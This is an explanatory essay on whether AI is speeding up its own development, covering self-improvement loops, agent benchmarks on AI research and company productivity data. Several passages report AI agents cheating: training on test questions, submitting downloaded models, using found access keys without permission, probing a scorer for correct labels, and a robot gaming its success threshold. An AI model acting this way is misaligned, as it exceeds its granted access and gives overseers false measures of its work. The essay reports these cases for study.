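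In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem many times, find out automatically whether each attempt worked, and learn from the successes. Software can run a program's tests or check each line of a formal proof. Developers can therefore use more compute to create new training material, without asking people for more examples. Better algorithms can also reduce how much data a model needs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that most algorithmic progress has this effect.

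Physical tests give feedback much more slowly than software tests. Oettl contrasts software, which AI can revise and test thousands of times on a computer, with drugs and chips, which need physical tests. Working one test at a time, an agent could run more than 50,000 ten-minute software tests in a year, but only 26 two-week biology experiments. A laboratory could run many experiments at once, but it would still have to wait two weeks for the results before using them to design the next ones.

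Much of AI research gives fast feedback, because an agent can change a piece of code and measure whether it runs faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as running a model more efficiently, and less with new architectures, which are harder to check. The only convincing test of an architecture may be a large training run, in which case compute limits the feedback. Research taste is also hard to train, because months may pass before anyone knows whether a project was a good choice.

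A lack of data would therefore be more likely to make progress uneven than to stop it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets better quickly at improving algorithms but much more slowly at other economically valuable work. The loop would stall only if further progress in AI research depended on skills that AI couldn't learn from quick tests, which may include research taste.

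### The length of a training run

A new model can't help with research until its training is complete. Chan and colleagues say frontier training runs can take three months or more. If runs always took that long, a company could train at most four generations a year, however many AI researchers it had. It could still apply gains in inference efficiency to the current model immediately. Growth could still be very fast, but Ord's analysis implies that with generations of fixed length, it would accelerate only if each generation brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

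More efficient training could shorten the runs. Suppose each generation of AI researchers halves the compute needed to train a model of a given standard. The company could train an equally good model in six weeks, or spend three months on a better one. It could also split the gain, making each run about 30% shorter than the last while using the equivalent of 41% more compute. Five runs would then take about eight and a half months instead of 15. This requires every generation to halve the compute again, which would become harder if returns diminished.

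The company could also use more of its chips for each training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's final training runs took only a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024, so there may be room to do this. But experiments would have to wait while the run used their chips, and steps that must happen in sequence would take as long as before.

A company could also keep improving the same model after its main training run, through fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools. If each round took two weeks, the company could complete six in the time it takes to train one new model. Besides the fivefold gains already described, Eth and Davidson report that one such improvement occasionally helps as much in a particular domain as using about a hundred times the training compute. Multiplying these gains together would be a mistake, because two methods may correct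 the same weakness, and a gain in one domain may not help in another. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either cheaper training or improvements to an existing model can go.

Training time seems more likely to delay an acceleration than to prevent one, because better software can shorten training runs. That would change if developers ran out of ways to improve existing models and training runs stopped getting shorter. Progress would then depend on how much each new generation added, and a larger AI workforce could not make the next one arrive sooner.

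## What happened when AI systems were set to improve themselves

Researchers have built many small versions of the improvement loop. In most of them, a language model proposes a change to a program, and the system tests the new version and keeps it if it scores well enough. People usually decide how the versions are scored, and the model proposing the changes usually stays the same throughout.

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), an early example from 2023, began with a short program that used a language model to improve other programs, and then applied that program to itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that the self-improved version was better than the original with GPT-4, but not with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Later systems rewrote whole coding agents instead of one short program.

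### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this for a realistic system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used tests instead of proofs.

The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents can change their tools and working methods, but not the language model, the archive or the rule for picking parents.

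The first agent solved 20% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50%, an average gain of about 0.4 percentage points per round. Progress was uneven, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents.

On Polyglot, a coding test in several programming languages, the score rose by 24 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but by only 16.5 points on the full test, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Luck may explain some of the difference, since an agent can get the top score partly by happening to do well on those 50 tasks.

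Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Gains in that version tapered off quickly, which suggests that the improved agents were better than the original at making further improvements. They leave open whether the full system would have kept improving in a longer run, but say the underlying model limits what it can achieve.

The paper's tests with other models support this. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the same code changes raised the score much less, from 23% to 33%.

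Later systems changed parts of the search that Zhang and colleagues had kept fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of an agent's descendants to guide the search. Hyperagents goes further by letting agents edit the procedure that modifies them, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

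*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms. A person provides a starting program and a way to score new versions automatically. Two Gemini models then suggest edits, and a database stores promising programs for later rounds to build on. The models and the scoring method stay fixed. The system did worse in tests where it used only a small model, and in tests where every attempt started from the original program.

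The number of successive changes varies by problem. It took 15 to produce one program that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers central to AI calculations. AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, matching the best known result in about 75% of them and beating it in about 20%.

One of AlphaEvolve's discoveries, a better way to divide up the work in an important matrix-multiplication kernel, sped up the training of Gemini itself. The kernel became 23% faster on average, but Gemini's total training time fell by only 1%. This implies that the kernel had accounted for roughly 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much.

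If a new Gemini model takes 180 days to develop, including a 90-day training run, a 1% saving in training time shortens the run by 0.9 days, or about 22 hours. The next model then arrives after 179.1 days, 0.5% sooner. If each new model led to one more 1% saving and nothing else changed, halving the length of the training run would take 69 models, or about 29 years.

The company could also keep the run at 90 days and train a slightly better model. But if training efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, ordinary progress produces a 1% gain every four days. A company would need about 90 discoveries of that size a year to match that pace.

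The calculation shows that an AI can improve its own training without noticeably changing when its successor arrives. We can't infer from it whether returns to research are high or low, because a 1% improvement can only speed up the loop slightly, even if r is well above 1.

AlphaEvolve's other savings may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve cut the time to optimise the kernel from several months of engineering to days, although Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the original time as weeks. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. But Novikov and colleagues describe the gains to AlphaEvolve's own infrastructure and models as moderate, and say these gains take months to benefit the next version.

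AlphaEvolve's search method can also be improved. The University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents explains that AlphaEvolve's models write each edit in one go and cannot test it or fix mistakes first. In March 2026, the chip company NVIDIA introduced AVO, which replaces this step with an agent that can do both.

### Karpathy's automated research loop

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a simple research loop called autoresearch in March 2026. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for up to five minutes, and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it goes back to the previous version. The agent's own model, the scoring method and the time limit stay fixed.

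Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, an average of one per 35 experiments. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. The time needed to train it to GPT-2's standard fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*. If the changes contributed equally, each cut the time by about 0.6%. In another run, on eight chips, the agent kept 29 of 276 changes, according to Garry's List. These totals don't show whether the gains were getting smaller, since that depends on the size and order of the improvements.

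A loop like this will also keep some changes by luck. If none of the proposals help and the scores differ only through random error, the tenth score has a one-in-ten chance of being the best so far. Chen and colleagues add up these chances to calculate how many useless changes a loop would accept, and their formula gives about six for 700 proposals. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which real errors may not be. Even so, the larger model's faster training is better evidence of progress than the number of changes the agent kept.

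The result is impressive because Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand. But a GPT-2-level model couldn't replace the agent that improved it. The loop would become recursive only if the same kind of search improved models that can do research.

### Loops that retrain the model

Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 project at Meta, changed the model's weights. The model wrote several answers to a question, graded them, and trained on those grades. The researchers hoped that better judgement and better answers would reinforce each other without being limited by human grading.

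Later research found a weakness in this approach, which is that a model that gives a wrong answer is likely to make the same mistake when it grades that answer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes evidence that rewards based on a model's confidence are too high for mistakes it is sure about, so training makes those mistakes more likely.

Research on "model collapse", much of it from 2024, raised the concern that rare information can disappear when each model trains on text from the previous one. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions an obscure fact, and the next model learns only from 1,000 texts that its predecessor wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of them mention the fact, in which case no later model in the chain can recover it.

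Developers can reduce this problem by continuing to use human data, or by training only on answers that pass an outside check, which provides information the model didn't already have. But according to the survey, the most contested question in the field is whether such loops keep improving or eventually degrade.

Several loops from 2026 that work on training data improved quickly and then stalled or got worse. Chen and colleagues describe ECG-RSI, whose average gains on seven outside tests were 13.07 points in the first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third. The second gain was 23% of the first. If each gain after the third were also 23% of the one before it, all further rounds together would add only about 0.1 points. DataFoundry did best after two rounds, and a third lowered its finance score from 66.1 to 58.3. Three rounds are too few to establish a long-term trend, but neither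 system's progress appears to be accelerating.

### Three reasons why gains level off

Test scores can level off while a system is still improving. Suppose each round halves the number of tasks an agent fails. If it starts by solving 50%, it will reach 75%, then 87.5%, then about 94%. The gains of 25, 12.5 and about 6 points resemble Chalmers's series that approaches a plateau, but a new test with harder tasks might show steady progress. Some of the mathematical problems AlphaEvolve worked on have a more fundamental limit, because the best known answer is probably already the best possible.

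Gains may also level off because the underlying model can't find any more improvements, even though higher test scores are still possible. STOP depended on GPT-4, and AlphaEvolve did worse with a small model, which suggests that the quality of the model matters. The limit is tighter when the model receives no new information. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) analyses a language model that repeatedly revises its own text using only its own criticism. The changes shrink exponentially until only small random ones remain. In an experiment on revising abstracts, the shrinking part of the change fell by about 60% each round.

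*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) found a slower decline in a loop that improves the code around a language model. With both Claude models tested, Haiku and Sonnet, the improvement per round was positive but shrank over time. If replacing the model with a better one makes the loop start improving again, the old model was probably the limit.

The score can also stop measuring what people care about. A system might exploit a flaw in the test, or make changes that help only with the tasks it practises on. Either way, the score inside the loop can keep rising after real progress has stopped. Chen and colleagues collected cases in which researchers measured both the score and real progress.

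| System | Result inside the loop | Result on a separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Mendel Gödel Machine (coding) | Rose from 50.8% to 93.2% | Rose by 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other tests |
| RRSI, without its measures against overfitting | 92.8, the highest of any version | 40.3, within a point of the starting system |
| A model trained on its own judgements | Pass rate rose from 72% to 94% | Stayed at 20% correct |
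| A robot learning new skills | New skills repeatedly passed their tests | Never completed the target task in 123 rounds |

The Mendel Gödel Machine improved, but much less than its practice score suggests. The model that judged its own answers did not improve. Judges from other model families also accepted many of its wrong answers, so a second AI judge might not have revealed the problem. The robot's test counted any position within a certain distance of the target as a success, and the robot learned to stop exactly at that distance.

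These cases don't show how common the problem is, because most of the 90 self-improvement studies that Chen and colleagues examined didn't report both kinds of score in a way that would reveal it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further than the experiments support in claiming that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". Most of the 90 studies reported only one run of the loop or didn't give the number of runs, and a loop that stalls once might get further on another attempt.

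Feedback can become uninformative without anyone gaming it. If a model fails every task in a category, for example, its score shows that something is wrong but not what to change. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a loop that repeatedly retrains a model and checks for this problem. The loop registers a plateau when the improvement per unit of added training data stays below a set threshold for several rounds. It then analyzes the model's mistakes in more detail, and at later plateaus it moves on to harder problems and then related tasks. If progress resumes, the earlier plateau came from the feedback and not from a limit on what the model could learn.

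### Whether the improver gets better

Self-improvement can accelerate only if the system gets better at making improvements as well as producing better products. Rising scores alone can't show that this is happening. Chen and colleagues give an example in which any improver would gain 0.1 from one starting point and 0.8 from another. If an early version works on the first and a later version on the second, the later one will seem far better, even though the two are equally good at making improvements.

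A fair test gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting system and the same budget. Only four of the 26 studies that claimed to produce a better improver did this. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver is weaker evidence because the agents being improved soon differed between the two runs.

In a fair test of a system called MetaRSI, the original improver raised the score by 4.9 points and the updated one raised it by 7.2. But in a test of AIDE², an agent that the system had discovered and one that people had designed started from the same point and reached final scores of 0.780 and 0.782. The system's developers called the result inconclusive. The MetaRSI result covers only one update to the improver. To demonstrate acceleration, researchers would have to repeat the test over many generations and find that the rate of improvement kept rising.

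### Small loops and loops that replace the whole model

A plateau in one of these experiments is weak evidence that a much larger loop would stall. Suppose better tools and instructions can at most double what a model achieves. A loop that changes only the tools and instructions will level off at twice the starting level. If the developers then train a new model that is three times as capable, improving its tools and instructions can raise performance to six times the original level, and the next model could take it to 18 times. The plateau in the first loop would not show whether each new model would be three times as capable as the last.

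The loops that retrain a model are somewhat closer to full self-improvement, so their early plateaus deserve more weight. But they typically adjust an existing model for a limited set of tasks. A company that replaced the whole model could also change its architecture, size and all of its training data, then use the new model to plan the next round.

Success in a small loop is limited evidence too. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a very simple agent, which left many easy improvements to find. Their best agent roughly matched the best open-source human-designed agent on SWE-bench, so the system may have been catching up with known methods more than discovering new ones. Small loops also produce results quickly and cheaply, while loops that train frontier models often can't.

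Developers can remove the limit imposed by a fixed model by replacing it, and they can write harder tests when systems approach the maximum score on the old ones. Misleading feedback is harder to avoid, because every loop needs a way to identify which changes are improvements. Keeping a useless change wastes a few minutes of computing in Karpathy's loop, but it could waste an entire training run in a loop that builds frontier models.

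## How AI agents perform when given real AI research

Each loop in those experiments had a starting program and a score to raise, and people usually supplied both. Human AI researchers also have to decide what to study, design the experiments and interpret the results. Researchers have tested AI agents on work ranging from speeding up code to answering the central question of an unpublished paper. The agents beat people on some well-defined tasks but did badly when they had to produce original research for a leading conference.

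### Making training code faster

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) survey earlier tests and point out that most give the agent a fixed target and score the result automatically. RE-Bench, an early example from 2024, compares agents with human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems under time limits.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar task that the company gives to every new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times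 as fast.

Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so we shouldn't expect real training runs to become 52 times faster. The 17-fold improvement from one model to the other is better evidence, since both models had the same task. The human figure is harder to interpret, because we can't tell from it how far a team of engineers would get in a month.

Agents have also done well on the NanoGPT speedrun. In May 2026, the company Prime Intellect published a large automated search in which, by its own account, its agents beat the human baseline. METR had looked for a search of this kind a month earlier and found none.

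### Turning a raw model into an assistant

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could produce a better model, rather than use faster code to produce the same model sooner. The agents worked on post-training, the stage after the main training run that turns a model into a useful assistant. Each agent received one of four small models, one of seven tests to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on a single H100 chip. It had to find or create the training data and write all the code itself.

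In one run, an agent using Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model's programming ability. It started training the model on about 203,000 examples, but ran out of time after nearly six hours, with 38% of the training complete. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a software error, and trained again on 30,000. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and running the agent itself cost $4.62.

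The best agent in March 2026, using Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% across all the tests, up from 7.5% for the raw models. The developers' post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised the raw models' average to 18.1% without any training, which makes the agent's gain less impressive.

In three cases, an agent beat the official version. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on a test of using software functions, compared with 67% for Google's version. But Google wanted a model that could do many things, while the agent had to improve only one. On competition mathematics, the top-ranked agent averaged 5%, compared with 29.2% for the official models. The agents were at a disadvantage, though, because official post-training takes thousands of hours of chip time.

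Scores rose quickly, from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that several later systems improved on such results by giving the agent's work more structure, for example by keeping an organised record of the datasets it had tried.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting finished models they had downloaded, or generating data without permission using access keys they had found. An AI judge checked each run for leaked test questions and substituted models, and offending runs received the raw model's score.

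### An open problem with a clear score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents an open problem in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents had to find a way to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. Wen and colleagues chose this problem because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

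They scored each method by how much of the performance gap it recovered:

(trained model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 80% after training on correct labels, a recovered gap of 0.23 means a score of 64.6%, and 0.97 means 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. Together they worked for 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

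The comparison favours the agents in several ways. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, and on some tasks they found the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted the ways the agents cheated.

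The discoveries only partly carried over to other settings. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another worked on mathematics but not programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they adapted the method badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

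This study also gives some evidence on whether copies think alike. Without instructions about where to start, the nine agents soon settled on the same few ideas. When each received a different, loosely worded research direction, they explored more widely, improved faster and finished with a better result. In early trials, however, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that planned their own work, which is at odds with the later gains on PostTrainBench. These findings don't settle how much structure agents need, which may depend on the task.

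### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to correct a small model. Every method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and an automatic check rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

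Chen, Wen and Kirchner scored each method by how much of the gap between the model's original behaviour and perfect behaviour it closed, averaged over three to five tests. They used a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together, so a method scored zero if it left even one test unimproved. The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. All ten of these methods also improved results on a test that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to larger models, in one case 4.7 times the size.

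For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

This result isn't decisive, because the researchers couldn't see how their ideas scored or revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. For three of the failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. A single round of feedback might have changed that. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't regard the test as a direct comparison, and add that researchers at frontier companies might have produced stronger ideas.

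In a further experiment, 30 new groups of agents started from a human idea and another 30 chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well. On problems like these, expert advice about which method to try seems to add little, at least once the agents have read the literature.

They also used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. The score covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix, so the two versions might differ much more elsewhere. Still, a model can apparently help train a more capable successor. This isn't yet a self-improving loop, because the changes improved the successor's behaviour,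 with no sign that they improved its ability to do research.

### Choosing the next step

An agent with a score can check whether its last idea worked, but researchers often have to choose the next step without one. To test how well models make such choices, Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when a person had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave various models the work up to that point and had them propose the next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the person's choice or the model's proposal was better.

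When the person had made a bad choice, Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was better 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's was better 64% of the time. But even a mediocre adviser will often improve on a choice already known to be bad. At 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The results suggest that newer models have better judgement than older ones, but not that they have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

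### The questions behind two unpublished papers

A few AI systems have written papers that passed peer review. In 2025, the developers of AI Scientist-v2 submitted three of its papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence, since developers can submit many papers and report only the successes. Peer review is also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again.

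In a different test, Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

The experiment used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits that developers can adjust separately by changing the model's weights. The other was about building an alarm that detects, without knowing the correct answers, when a model for analysing tables has become less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, extra credit for experiments and full internet access.

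The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed human help with only one technical bug. This surprised most of the 12 collaborators who had made predictions beforehand. Eleven of them had answered a question about whether an agent would get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve, and nine had expected it would. The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the authors' own early ideas.

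The problems began when the agents tested those hypotheses. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The alarm agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests with artificial data. It then spent the remaining days writing a paper arguing that no such approach could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

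Both agents could ask AI reviewers for feedback. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts. But it listed the serious problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of designing a better experiment or starting again. Both spent less than half of their $3,000. They also ignored several instructions, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them.

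Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm test with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. This agent made better use of real data, but it spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly. It didn't produce a novel contribution either.

### How much two papers can show

Agents with a fairly high success rate could still fail on two questions. If they could answer half of all such questions well enough for a top conference, they would fail on both of two randomly chosen ones 25% of the time. At a success rate of 78%, they would still fail on both about 5% of the time. Repeating the experiment on the same question makes a software fault a less likely explanation, but doesn't show how agents would do on other questions.

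The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to submit something, which may have pushed one of them towards a negative result that a person would have abandoned. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Given how poor the papers were, I see little reason to think these problems changed the verdicts, but the problems make it harder to say exactly what the agents lacked. The collaborators disagree about whether it was creativity, judgement or the ability to let go of an early idea.

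### What the successful tasks have in common

In the alignment studies, the agents could find out within hours whether an idea had worked. When tests are this quick, making many attempts can compensate for mediocre judgement. If each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a real improvement, five attempts have only a 10% chance of producing at least one, but 150 attempts have a 95% chance. Repetition would help much less in research where every test is slow. Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect this problem even in their own field, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days.

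A score also helps an agent recognise a dead end. Wen and colleagues observed that an agent could study the records of a failed training run, find that the settings were wrong, and rescue the idea. The agents writing papers had no measure of their progress towards an answer. They gave up promising ideas after one weak test and kept working on papers that their reviewers had repeatedly rejected.

Better AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing score. Developers could then train agents to write papers that those reviewers approve, much as they train models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. But the reviewers' record so far doesn't show that they can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

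In all of these studies, people chose the problem, and in the successful ones they also built the tests. Those tasks could be a small part of the work or the most important part. Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, with new ideas like the transformer arriving only every few years. On that view, agents that never develop research taste could still speed up progress a great deal. The NanoGPT speedrun supports this, since its gains came largely from modest ideas. But Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the past gains in training efficiency that they could explain to just two changes. If future progress is equally concentrated, agents that are excellent at small improvements could still miss most of the potential gain.

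Newer models may already do better. Kirgis and colleagues found that letting Claude Opus 4.8 reason for longer improved its writing and its use of the literature, though the main failures remained. They plan to test stronger models on more papers. But Chan and colleagues found that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks. These tasks are closer to engineering than to choosing a research question, so AI may still have gaps in engineering, where it is strongest.

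## What company records show about whether AI is speeding up AI progress

Tests on chosen problems don't show how much AI helps in an ordinary week at the companies that build it. Those companies keep records of their own research, and the figures that reach the public measure four different things:

- AI's share of the work, such as the percentage of new code that AI writes.
- Output per employee, or how much each person gets done with AI's help.
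- The pace of AI progress, or how quickly successive models improve.
- AI's effect on that pace, which is the difference between the actual pace and what it would have been without AI.

A self-improvement loop depends on AI's effect on the pace of AI progress. That effect is also the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody can repeat the past year without AI.

AI can do a high share of the work at almost any level of total output. If AI writes 80% of a company's code, total output has risen fivefold if people still write as much as before, but hasn't risen at all if they now write a fifth as much.

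More output doesn't necessarily mean faster progress either. Suppose a research project takes ten days, with three days of coding, two of deciding what to test and five of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project still takes about 7.4 days, so research goes only 36% faster. The engineers could instead spend the same three days writing eight times as much code. If the extra code is for charts and tools they wouldn't have bothered with before, the project may still take ten days.

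### What the companies report

The companies' figures are all self-reported. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged (accepted into its own software) in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code instead of just suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked for longer without help.

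Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The news site Tom's Hardware adds that nobody has audited these figures, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public. It also reports that Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months.

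Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which Chan and colleagues describe as completing the work with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, and they could make the same mistakes as Claude about how much help it needed. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam says that in the same data, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks but completes none fully autonomously.

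Even a 26% share might have only a modest effect on the pace of research. If those tasks had taken up 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, the same staff could do about 35% more research. The effect would be larger if Claude also sped up the tasks it didn't lead, and smaller if the staff spent much of their time supervising it.

OpenAI's less favorable account, from September 2026, groups real research tasks by how long they would take a person and records how often the company's models completed them with and without human help. Naam reports that the models succeeded without help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of the year, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person roughly 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. By comparison, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on three-hour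 tasks in METR's coding tests.

Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder for AI than standard tests suggest, though he acknowledges that the tasks aren't directly comparable. Another possible explanation for the flat trend is that researchers hand over harder problems as models improve. The measure also doesn't count AI's work on a task it nearly finishes before a person steps in, even if that work saves the person hours.

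### Asking the staff

Companies also ask employees how much AI helps them. The answers are hard to interpret, because "four times as productive" can mean several things. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a strict definition. A company gets a fourfold gain if it would be equally happy to give up AI and have its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level.

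One of 18 researchers in an internal Anthropic survey thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist. Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help was probably too small to explain why Mythos was so good.

By October 2026, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and had given them in informal Slack polls. Gains in individual productivity also don't produce an equal gain for the company.

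METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of surveys in May 2026, when it reviewed part of the company's February risk report. Anthropic had argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR thought the staff survey behind this argument provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

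METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that came after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

### METR's investigation inside Anthropic

METR later examined Anthropic much more closely, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The data included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and estimates of how quickly algorithms were improving. The public version of the findings is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

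METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

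The result depends on how METR analyses the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

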